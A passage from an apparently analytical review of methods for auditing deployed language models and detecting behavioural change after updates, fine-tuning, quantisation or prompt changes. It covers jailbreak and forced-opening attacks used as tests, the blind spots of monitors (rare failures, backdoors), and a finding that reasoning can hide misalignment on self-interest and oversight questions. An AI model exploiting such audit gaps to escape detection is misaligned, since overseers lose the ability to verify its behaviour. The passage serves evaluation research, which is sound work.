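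The Claude result also makes the replicates harder to interpret. Anthropic may have changed how it serves the model, or some models may vary this much from one run to the next. Facchini repeated the audit only once on each model and can't tell which explanation is right. GPT-5.6 Sol looks unstable too, because its effect rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of one September run.

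The joint p-value of 0.005 may also overstate the evidence for statistical reasons. Facchini used a special resampling method for the individual contrasts because 36 names is a small sample, but the joint p-value appears to come from the standard formula, which tends to exaggerate significance in small samples. Running the same joint test on the five-week pair, where little should have changed, would be a natural check, but the paper gives only contrast-by-contrast results for that pair.

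Facchini designed the first round to study founder bias and, as the paper acknowledges, wrote the hypotheses about lasting biases and expiring audits only after seeing the first two rounds. Those rounds can show that the data fit the theory, but they aren't an independent test of it. The third study is stronger because Facchini fixed the predicted direction before collecting the data, though its main analysis departs from the original plan by using a different measure of the money awarded.

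The paper is a single-author preprint. Facchini used Claude to draft much of the text and to help write the analysis scripts, and has posted the raw responses and code so that others can check the figures. The same request produced a somewhat different pattern of bias a year later, and successor models differed more. I would trust these descriptive results more than the paper's explanation for them.

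### A bias shared by many models, evidence about one

Facchini's explanation, called evidence anchoring, distinguishes where a property resides from who controls the model. A property can belong to one model, like a flaw introduced by a botched update, or to a whole class of models, perhaps because developers train them on similar data. Control can lie with the organisation accountable for the system or with an outside provider.

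Facchini mainly considers a bias shared by a class of models, in a model that a provider controls. The elite effect was positive in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five providers. But an auditor can measure only one model at a time, and the provider can change or retire that model, so the evidence goes out of date while the bias persists. By contrast, a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when that model changes, so an audit can remain accurate for as long as the bank leaves the system alone. Facchini didn't test this case.

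The theory suggests two remedies. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, or providers could keep versions stable, announce changes and identify the model in every response. Facchini's review of contracts and notice periods found no provider that was bound to do all three.

Auditing a class of models is difficult because it is hard to know which properties its members share. Facchini chose the elite effect partly because it was large and present in every model, so its persistence is less surprising. By contrast, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen models used to screen job applications, found a racial bias that reversed in later generations. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. With only one model from that year, the trend is uncertain. Even so, an auditor who assumed the older bias was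 permanent would have looked for discrimination against the wrong group in the later models.

Some traits may be shared by models of the same generation or from the same developer. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found that whether a model holds a position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends on its developer.

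Whether an audit result still holds also depends on what the audit concluded. GPT-4.1's elite effect was above 0.20, the conventional threshold for a small effect, in all three rounds. A certificate stating that the model gives elite founders a noticeable advantage would have stayed true, but one that gave the effect as 0.47 would not. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect fell below that threshold in five weeks, from 0.34 in September to 0.17 in October, although the change was not significant at name level.

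### A reversal in ChatGPT-5 and sudden refusals

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found the largest change in these repeated audits. It studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of mania or belief in conspiracies. A second model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and a grader scored the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside support.

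They compared their early October 2025 results with an existing set from mid-August. Both sets used the same 14 opening prompts and GPT-5 as the grader. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar order of magnitude. They accessed the model as gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT was using.

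The comparison uses only fourteen conversations, and it includes no repeat runs close together in time to show how much scores vary by chance. ChatGPT-4o serves as a control, because it went through the same procedure and its scores stayed roughly the same. A general change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models' scores. The size of the reversal is less certain, because human graders who scored the October conversations found a ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour of about 2.6 to 1, much lower than the automated grader's ratio.

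Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such changes make safety benchmarking practically worthless, since a repeat of the August test on ChatGPT-4o would have given much the same result. Their results do show that the auditor has to test the product people use. In October, ChatGPT-4o behaved harmfully almost twice as much through the API as on the ChatGPT website, so regular retests through the API could miss a change that affects website users.

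More frequent testing helps show when a model changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records their refusals. GPT-4.1's refusals of material related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in early September. The researchers found no announcement of either change.

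Overall refusal rates in that study ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, so a single total could easily have hidden both shifts. But some jumps will appear by chance in a search across 52 categories and several models. Dai and colleagues suggest possible links to the conflict in Gaza and a Texas abortion bill, but they present these as leads to investigate.

### What the repeated audits agree on

The studies all found uneven changes. GPT-4.1 kept most of its preference for elite universities but lost its preference for French names, and ChatGPT-5's results reversed while ChatGPT-4o's barely changed. A successful retest of one property is therefore weak evidence about another. Some changes could be matched to an announcement, but the answers alone weren't enough to identify the cause.

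The results also fit the expectation that a dated snapshot is safer than an alias. The snapshot's results changed modestly in a year, while the alias's results reversed in two months. But this comparison covers only two models, tested on different tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 changed noticeably in five weeks without any announced redirection.

Kaplan criticises earlier studies, including those by Chen and by Kirgis and their colleagues, for not stating the smallest change they could detect. Facchini states it but uses only one replicate per model, so the normal range of variation remains poorly known. More replicates need not be expensive, since Parikh runs fixed public tests on each new release for a few dollars per model or less. However, developers can see public tests and may train on them, deliberately or by accident, so an auditor should keep some prompts private. If the model improves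 only on the public prompts, its behaviour in ordinary use has probably not changed.

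## Experiments on how modifications alter audited behaviour

Repeated audits can show that a served model has changed, but they rarely identify the cause. In a controlled experiment, researchers make one known change to a model and compare both versions' answers to the same prompts. Fine-tuning or quantising a model usually requires its weights, so most of these experiments use open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The exact figures may not apply to larger models.

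### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, usually to adapt a model to one task. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that it can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) reports a loss of safety of up to 25 per cent after training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

Developers can easily miss a loss of safety if they test only the skill they trained. *SafeTune* (2026) trained Meta's open model Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions held steady, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. The researchers then tried to restore the refusals by adjusting the model's weights. The method that best balanced safety and medical ability raised the refusal rate to 72.0 per cent.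 A cruder method, applied at full strength, cut it to 13.5 per cent and also damaged the model's medical ability.

Other experiments found smaller or opposite effects. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless data sets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data, then less common. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average than before. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and Qwen-3-4B, which started with a high rate of harmful answers, improved. Among the medical models tested in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer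 than its base model, whereas Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

The topic of training data is a poor guide to its effect on a model's behaviour. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on five mixtures of unrelated tasks and found that its answers became more toxic on average. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a reference model deliberately tuned to refuse less.

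*DataShield* (2026) offers a partial explanation. After harmless fine-tuning, the models' internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models had become more inclined to comply. An auditor who checked only whether a model recognises harmful requests would miss this change.

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from scoring, because most use a second model to judge the answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing the instructions to the same judge moved DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Comparing a model before and after a modification therefore requires the same judge with the same instructions.

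Safety scores can be misleading even when the same judge model is used throughout. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some of the models began answering safety prompts with a single letter or word. The judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so the scores showed reduced safety when the models had actually lost ability. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up made safety scores vary surprisingly widely, as reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Scores from one fine-tuned copy are therefore weak evidence about another, even if both were trained on the same data.

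### Quantisation

Quantisation can make a model refuse less often without lowering its text quality, yet developers often assume that a quantised model is still safe if it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points.

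Seven of those nine combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for storing weights in 4 bits. In milder formats (5-, 6- and 8-bit, and a different 4-bit format called Q4_K_M), the judge's refusal rate never changed by more than 3 points.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made 4-bit copies of three models and tested them in two ways. In one test, Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply to 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the other, Kaya gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get round refusals. The table shows the change in the share of replies that did what the prompt asked.

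| Model | Opening words supplied | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The Llama result is not clearly an improvement in safety, because the 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. For Qwen2.5, an AI judge's scores gave a result of 6.2 points, while Kaya's own labels gave 19.4, with an interval from 6 to 33.

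Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. Their effects averaged close to zero, which suggests that the pattern of the rounding error matters as well as its size. Halving Llama's real rounding error left its predictions of ordinary text almost unchanged, yet its rate of complying with jailbreaks was still 5.8 points lower, a change that a check of general quality would probably have missed.

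The pattern may help explain why audits of the same model disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often than the original. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy of that model showed no clear change on jailbreaks, and the GPTQ copy complied less often. The two studies also used different prompts, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the copies themselves. Either way, the practical advice for auditors is to test each compressed copy against its original.

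In *QuantiBias* (2026), by contrast, refusals stayed intact as precision fell, but bias in open-ended answers grew worse.

### A changed system prompt

A new system prompt can also have a large effect. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested models with neutral and security-minded prompts and measured recall, the share of cases they flagged out of those they should have flagged. With a neutral user prompt, changing only the system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8 to 98.5 per cent. Averaged over both kinds of user prompt, the change raised recall by 32.0 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 37.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

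High recall can simply mean that a model flags more often, since one that flags everything scores 100 per cent. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured models' willingness to refuse separately from their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They tested eight types of safety prompt at three levels of clarity. The prompts mainly changed willingness to refuse, with smaller and less consistent effects on the ability to tell requests apart. Clearer instructions produced more refusals without reliably improving that ability.

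An auditor who re-tests a model after a prompt change needs to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose a new prompt raises refusals of harmful requests from 80 to 90 per cent and refusals of harmless ones from 5 to 20 per cent. A test with only harmful requests would show an improvement and miss the fourfold increase in needless refusals for ordinary users.

### The Joint Research Centre's two approaches

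*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes turning such comparisons into a single measure of change to determine when a modified model differs enough from the original to count as a new one under the EU's AI Act. The proposal comes from outside experts and is not Commission policy.

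In Pacchiardi and colleagues' first approach, the auditor tests both models directly. One way is to estimate each model's ability level in four broad cognitive domains and add up the absolute differences to get a distance between the models. If the levels move from 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.5 to 3.5, 4.0, 2.3 and 3.5, the distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. They prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction accumulate.

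Alternatively, the auditor can compare answers to individual multiple-choice questions with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would match. If both models get 80 per cent of four-option questions right, they would both be right on 64 per cent and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so their expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they agree on 90 per cent, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

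The preferred version of CAPA uses the probability a model gives each option, so an unsure model can score low even against an identical copy. If a model always assigns 70 per cent probability to the right answer and 10 per cent to each of three wrong answers, observed and expected agreement are both 0.52 and the score is 0. An auditor would need to compare the original model with itself before treating a low score as a sign of change.

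Pacchiardi and colleagues favour ability profiles over CAPA because profiles capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. This seems the wrong emphasis for many safety audits. The clinical assistant in *SafeTune* kept its medical score while its refusals fell by 29.5 points, and an ability profile could easily miss such a change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and they leave a profile of tendencies to future work.

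The second approach predicts the change in a model's ability profile from facts about the modification, such as its cost, the computing power and data it used, or the number of bits left after quantisation. This would be quicker and cheaper than testing. In the proposed experiment, researchers would apply a modification at several strengths to several models, measure how the ability profiles change and check whether the strength predicts the change.

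They ran no such experiments, and they propose no threshold for either approach because they consider it a policy choice. Kaya's results suggest that bit count is a poor predictor of changes in refusals. The AWQ copy and the standard 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B used the same number of bits per weight, but only the standard one changed clearly on jailbreaks. Bit count might still predict changes in ability. Neither approach would treat a new system prompt as a modification of the model, because a prompt changes the system around the model.

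### An interval and a tolerance

Any threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose an auditor gives an old and a new model the same 1,000 test items. Only the old model is right on 35 items and only the new one is right on 25, so the new model's accuracy is 1 percentage point lower.

The standard error of the change in accuracy, calculated from the disagreements, is √(35 + 25 − (35 − 25)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000, or 0.77 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −2.5 to +0.5 points. This range includes zero, and a standard test gives p = 0.25, so the auditor has not detected a difference.

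That is a weak reason to call the models equivalent. Suppose the auditor decided before the test that a change of up to 2 points either way would be acceptable. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain of 2 points or more. At the 5 per cent level, this means checking that the 90 per cent interval lies entirely within the tolerance. Here it runs from −2.3 to +0.3, so the data do not rule out an unacceptable loss. The same data would have met a tolerance of 3 points, so the auditor has to set the tolerance in advance.

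The next table keeps the same proportions and varies only the number of items.

| Items | Old alone right, new alone right | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7, 5 | 0.77 | −3.8 to +1.8 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 35, 25 | 0.25 | −2.3 to +0.3 | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 140, 100 | 0.01 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes |

The smallest test shows the least sign of a difference only because it can detect so little, while the largest detects a real loss and also shows that it is acceptable. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) puts it, "Detection is not certification". It is also a mistake to treat every detectable difference as important. In *NOLLI* (2026), a study of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed detectably between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points, within the study's 10-point tolerance. When there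 are few disagreements, the simple formula above becomes unreliable, and Newcombe's method for paired proportions, used in *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), is a better choice.

Choosing the tolerance requires judging the consequences of a change that size. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the groups of models to be distinguished were 30 to 48 points apart. In a test of dangerous requests, a 5-point tolerance would allow up to 50 more harmful answers per 1,000. An auditor can also report the tightest tolerance the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, and let readers decide whether it is good enough. In the 1,000-item example, that tolerance is about 2.3 points.

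### Labels only where the models disagree

The auditor in the example needs the correct answers to only 60 of the 1,000 items. The models gave the same answers on the other 940, so their accuracy on those items is equal. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to approve or reject updates with fewer human labels.

The original and updated models process the same stream of requests. If they disagree on 0.4 per cent of them, the update can't have reduced accuracy by more than 0.4 points, even if the updated model is wrong every time they disagree. The method keeps an upper limit on the disagreement rate and returns "safe" once that limit drops below the tolerated loss in accuracy. This stage needs no labels.

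If the models disagree too often for that, people label a random sample of the disagreements. A case with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, so the sample represents all the disagreements. As labels arrive, the method updates an interval for the loss of accuracy. It returns "safe" when the whole interval is below the tolerance and "regression" when the whole interval is above zero. A loss between zero and the tolerance can correctly receive either verdict, depending on which condition the interval meets first.

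An ordinary 95 per cent interval loses its guarantee if the auditor keeps checking and stops when the result is convenient. Balachandran uses a wider interval that allows for continuous checking. It can be set so that the chance of ever issuing a false verdict on an update is at most 5 per cent, however often the auditor checks. The guarantee assumes that the mix of requests stays the same and that nobody picks cases to label because the outcome already looked bad, for example after a user complained.

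With a tolerance of 1 point, 56 per cent of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates finished without any labels. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed on more than 1 per cent of requests, the median audit used 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every request. Within 5,000 requests, the method also caught 651 of 660 deliberately introduced losses of at least 2 points.

Most of these tests used simple classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.4 billion parameters. The guarantee covers only average accuracy on tasks with definite answers, so it excludes the many safety audits in which a judge scores open-ended replies. Using disagreement between the original and modified models would also save little work in those audits, because the wording of their replies almost always differs. Even Kaya's 8-bit copies reproduced the original's text in only 7 to 35 per cent of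 replies.

The method also needs the old model to be running, so a deployer may have to make the comparison before the provider retires it.

### Rare failures behind a stable average

Suppose 5 of 1,000 test items concern drug overdoses, and the old model answers all five correctly. The new model gets those five wrong but answers five more spelling items correctly. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but a pharmacist would refuse to use the new model.

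Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an overall score hides. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 13 to 21 per cent of responses flipped on three data sets even where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. But most flips may matter little. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the judge's label changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts with no clear overall shift, probably because many replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. So an auditor can concentrate on the flips in the few categories where a single failure would be serious.

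Separate tests for each category help if the auditor knows the categories in advance. When Balachandran introduced losses into single categories of requests, the method detected 89 per cent of those losses. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

Very rare failures may not appear in a test. If an update raises the rate of a dangerous answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, average accuracy falls by only 0.09 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 random items has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such answer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 items with no failures. An auditor needs far fewer prompts if they are written to provoke the failure, but the failure rate on those prompts may differ greatly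 from the rate in ordinary use.

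## Statistical tests for a changed model

A customer or regulator with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers, which vary even when the model stays the same. To detect a change, statisticians test the null hypothesis that the service gives each possible answer with the same probability as a reference. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights, which the auditor runs on its own computers. For a closed model, it is usually a set of answers that the auditor saved from the same service during the audit.

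Three numbers describe a statistical test for a changed model. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test reports a change when there is none. The power is the chance that it detects a particular change that has happened. The third is the number of requests it needs. Improving one of these usually worsens another. Suppose a model refused 90 per cent of harmful requests during the audit and now refuses 86 per cent. With 1,000 requests both during the audit and now, and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a standard test has about a 79 per cent chance of detecting the drop. With 250 requests each time, the chance falls to 28 per cent.

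The auditor also has to decide what to compare. Comparing whole texts can reveal almost any change, including harmless ones, while comparing refusal rates reveals only changes in how often the model refuses. In both cases, the tolerance the auditor chose beforehand determines whether a detected change matters.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole texts. Their test works as follows:

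1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages.
2. The auditor collects about ten completions of each prompt from the reference and ten from the service. Each completion has up to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. For every pair of completions of the same prompt, a program calculates the share of positions where both have the same token. Statisticians call a function that scores the similarity of two texts a string kernel.
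4. The program combines the average similarities into one distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. The program repeatedly shuffles the completions between the two samples and recalculates the MMD, to show how large it can get by chance.

The formula for the distance is:

MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

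Suppose completions match at 20 per cent of positions within the reference sample, at 24 per cent within the service's sample and at 20.5 per cent between the two. The MMD is 0.20 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.205 = 0.03. If the service matched the reference, the three percentages would be roughly equal and the MMD close to zero. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give an MMD of 0.03 or more, the p-value is about 0.004 and the auditor reports a difference.

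Counting matching positions picks up partial overlap between completions. Counting only identical completions would be simpler, but a model rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice in a small sample. However, counting by position misses differences in which words occur together. If one model answers "yes, always" or "no, never" in equal shares and another answers "yes, never" or "no, always" in equal shares, each word is equally common in both models' answers at each position, so the MMD is zero.

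Gao and colleagues made quantised and watermarked versions of five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as coming from a particular model. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it missed a typical change about one time in four. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test detected fine-tuning of a Llama model more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when these were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopaedia text. This suggests that an auditor doesn't need to guess what a provider trained on.

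In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular host, across nine hosts and four of Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if its output differed from that of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven deviated, eight on Wikipedia text and three only on coding or chat prompts, so an auditor who used only one kind of prompt could have missed some. Each check cost less than $1.

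Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights (an MMD of 0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But a large distance between texts doesn't always mean a large difference in quality. On coding tasks, the MMD accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences.

These results are out of date because hosts have since changed both their software and their models. The count of eleven also doesn't explain why an endpoint deviated, since quantisation, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting could each be the cause. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of four hosts, out of nine, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that no host saw the results before publication.

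### Testing every day

A provider can change a model on any day, so an auditor may want to repeat the test daily. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests of an unchanged model is about 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰). If every test reuses the same saved reference answers, the tests aren't independent, and one unrepresentative reference sample can cause false alarms for days in a row, which the auditor could easily mistake for a lasting change.

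The simplest way to limit false alarms across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it when comparing many features of two sets of texts, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. Each feature is compared using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Based on thousands of generated reviews, news stories and tweets, the paper reports that even simple features can distinguish language models.

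For 30 daily tests, the correction reduces each day's false-alarm rate to 0.17 per cent. It works whether or not the tests are independent, but it makes each test less likely to detect a real change. A daily test that would catch a change 80 per cent of the time without the correction would catch it only about 37 per cent of the time with it. The auditor also has to set the number of tests in advance, which is awkward when monitoring has no planned end.

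Richter and colleagues avoid both problems with a sequential test, which accumulates evidence from one prompt to the next. The auditor sends each prompt to the certified model and to the current one, then scores both answers from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models' scores differ. Each prompt changes the gambler's wealth by this rule:

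new wealth = old wealth × (1 + f(certified model's score) − f(current model's score)) ÷ e^ε

Here f is a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts how the scores tend to differ. The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference the auditor will accept. Dividing by e^ε takes away a little of the gambler's money on every prompt, and a difference within the tolerance is too small to win it back on average.

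The auditor reports a change when the gambler's wealth reaches 20. If the model has stayed within the tolerance, the game is at best fair, so the gambler's average wealth can't exceed 1. If more than 5 per cent of such games reached 20 and stopped there, they alone would push the average above 1. So at most 5 per cent can ever reach 20, however long the auditor keeps testing. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, whereas an ordinary test limits it only for one day.

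Suppose a change in the model makes the wealth grow by a steady 1 per cent per prompt. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 300 prompts with no tolerance, or about 490 with a tolerance of 0.0038. Richter and colleagues used 0.0038 in their strictest setting because it was the difference they measured between Llama 3 8B and the same model with altered sampling settings.

They tried the method on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from Meta, Google and Mistral after partly removing the safety training from ten copies of each. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, it detected even the least altered copies of Meta's Llama model almost 80 per cent of the time. When they compared each model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5 per cent over 4,000 prompts.

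Like Balachandran's method, this one needs the old model to stay available, unless the auditor has saved many of its answers. Late changes also take longer to detect. After 1,000 prompts with no change, the fees at a tolerance of 0.0038 reduce the gambler's wealth to about 0.02. Reaching 20 from there takes more than twice as many prompts as reaching it from 1.

### Near-ties as a cheap alarm

Collecting hundreds of full answers per check becomes expensive for an auditor who monitors many services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first token of each answer. It looks for prompts, called border inputs, on which the model is evenly split between two or more first tokens.

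A model gives every possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness remains, and near zero the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens with scores a and b are well ahead of the rest, then at temperature T:

probability of the first token = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b) ÷ T))

When the scores are tied, this probability is 50 per cent at any temperature. If an update then raises a by 0.01, the probability becomes 50.25 per cent at a temperature of 1, and noticing the change would take a huge number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995 per cent, so a handful of samples is enough. A prompt where one token scores well above the rest is no use, because the model gives the same token before and after the update.

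Exact ties between a model's top two tokens should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small irregularities in how servers calculate produce many. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times to create a reference. A later check takes three samples from each of five border inputs, or 15 tokens in all. It uses five inputs because an unchanged model that chooses evenly between two tokens will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time on a single input, but only about one time in 1,000 on all five.

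Chauvin and colleagues made controlled changes to nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters by fine-tuning them, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Their method scored 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A version of Gao and colleagues' test run at temperature zero scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues' method still scored 0.87 when the only change was one training step on one example.

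More recently, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, in which the alarm score stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the host redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others, both involving the same DeepSeek model at other hosts, may have had a similar cause. The 2024 study counted endpoints that differed from the published weights, whether or not they had changed recently, so comparing the two counts doesn't show whether hosts have become more or less faithful to those weights.

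The method doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78 per cent. On two others, the host hid the model's reasoning, so outsiders couldn't see the first token. High sensitivity is also a drawback, because new hardware or a software update could break a tie without affecting anything the auditor certified. A positive result is therefore most useful as a reason to run a fuller test.

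Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues write that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The MMD shrinks with the square of the affected share, so a bug that affects a random 16 per cent of requests produces only 2.6 per cent (0.16²) of the MMD it would produce if it affected all of them.

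### The smallest shift in disposition a test can resolve

A broken tie does not show whether a model has become more willing to help with a crime or less willing to be switched off. Kaplan calls such tendencies a model's disposition and built a set of prompts to measure changes in them: 30 questions on self-interest (whether the model takes more resources or access than its task needs), 30 on accepting human oversight, and 35 harmful requests. Each self-interest and oversight question has six wordings. A second model classifies every reply as aligned or not.

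Kaplan calibrated the instrument on known cases by fine-tuning two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. In 120 null tests, which compared a model with itself, the 95 per cent interval wrongly excluded zero 3 times, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects a drift of that size 80 per cent of the time. When Qwen reasoned before answering, it gave the aligned reply to about 95 per cent of the self-interest questions, and the smallest detectable drift was about 3 percentage points. Llama's replies varied more, so its smallest detectable drift was 8 to 11 points. For harmful requests, the figure was 11 to 23 points across the two models. A model whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell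 from 87 to 77 per cent could therefore easily pass the test.

Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would help much less, because the classifier accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability. Tracking rare behaviours takes especially large samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

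The most important finding for auditors is that reasoning can hide misalignment. Kaplan compared a Qwen model whose training answers were 75 per cent harmful with one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the first model was only 1.2 points less aligned on self-interest, well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30.4 points less aligned. Just 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. A provider that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that the audit missed. Auditors should test both settings if the service allows it.

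Kaplan's thresholds come from two small models with deliberately induced drift, so they may not apply to large commercial models. The error figures in the following table can't be ranked because each team chose its own changes to detect.

| Test | Answers needed per check | Error rates in experiments | Smallest changes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: whole texts | 250 from the service, 250 from the reference | 5% false alarms; median power 77.4% | One pass through 1,000 training examples, caught over half the time |
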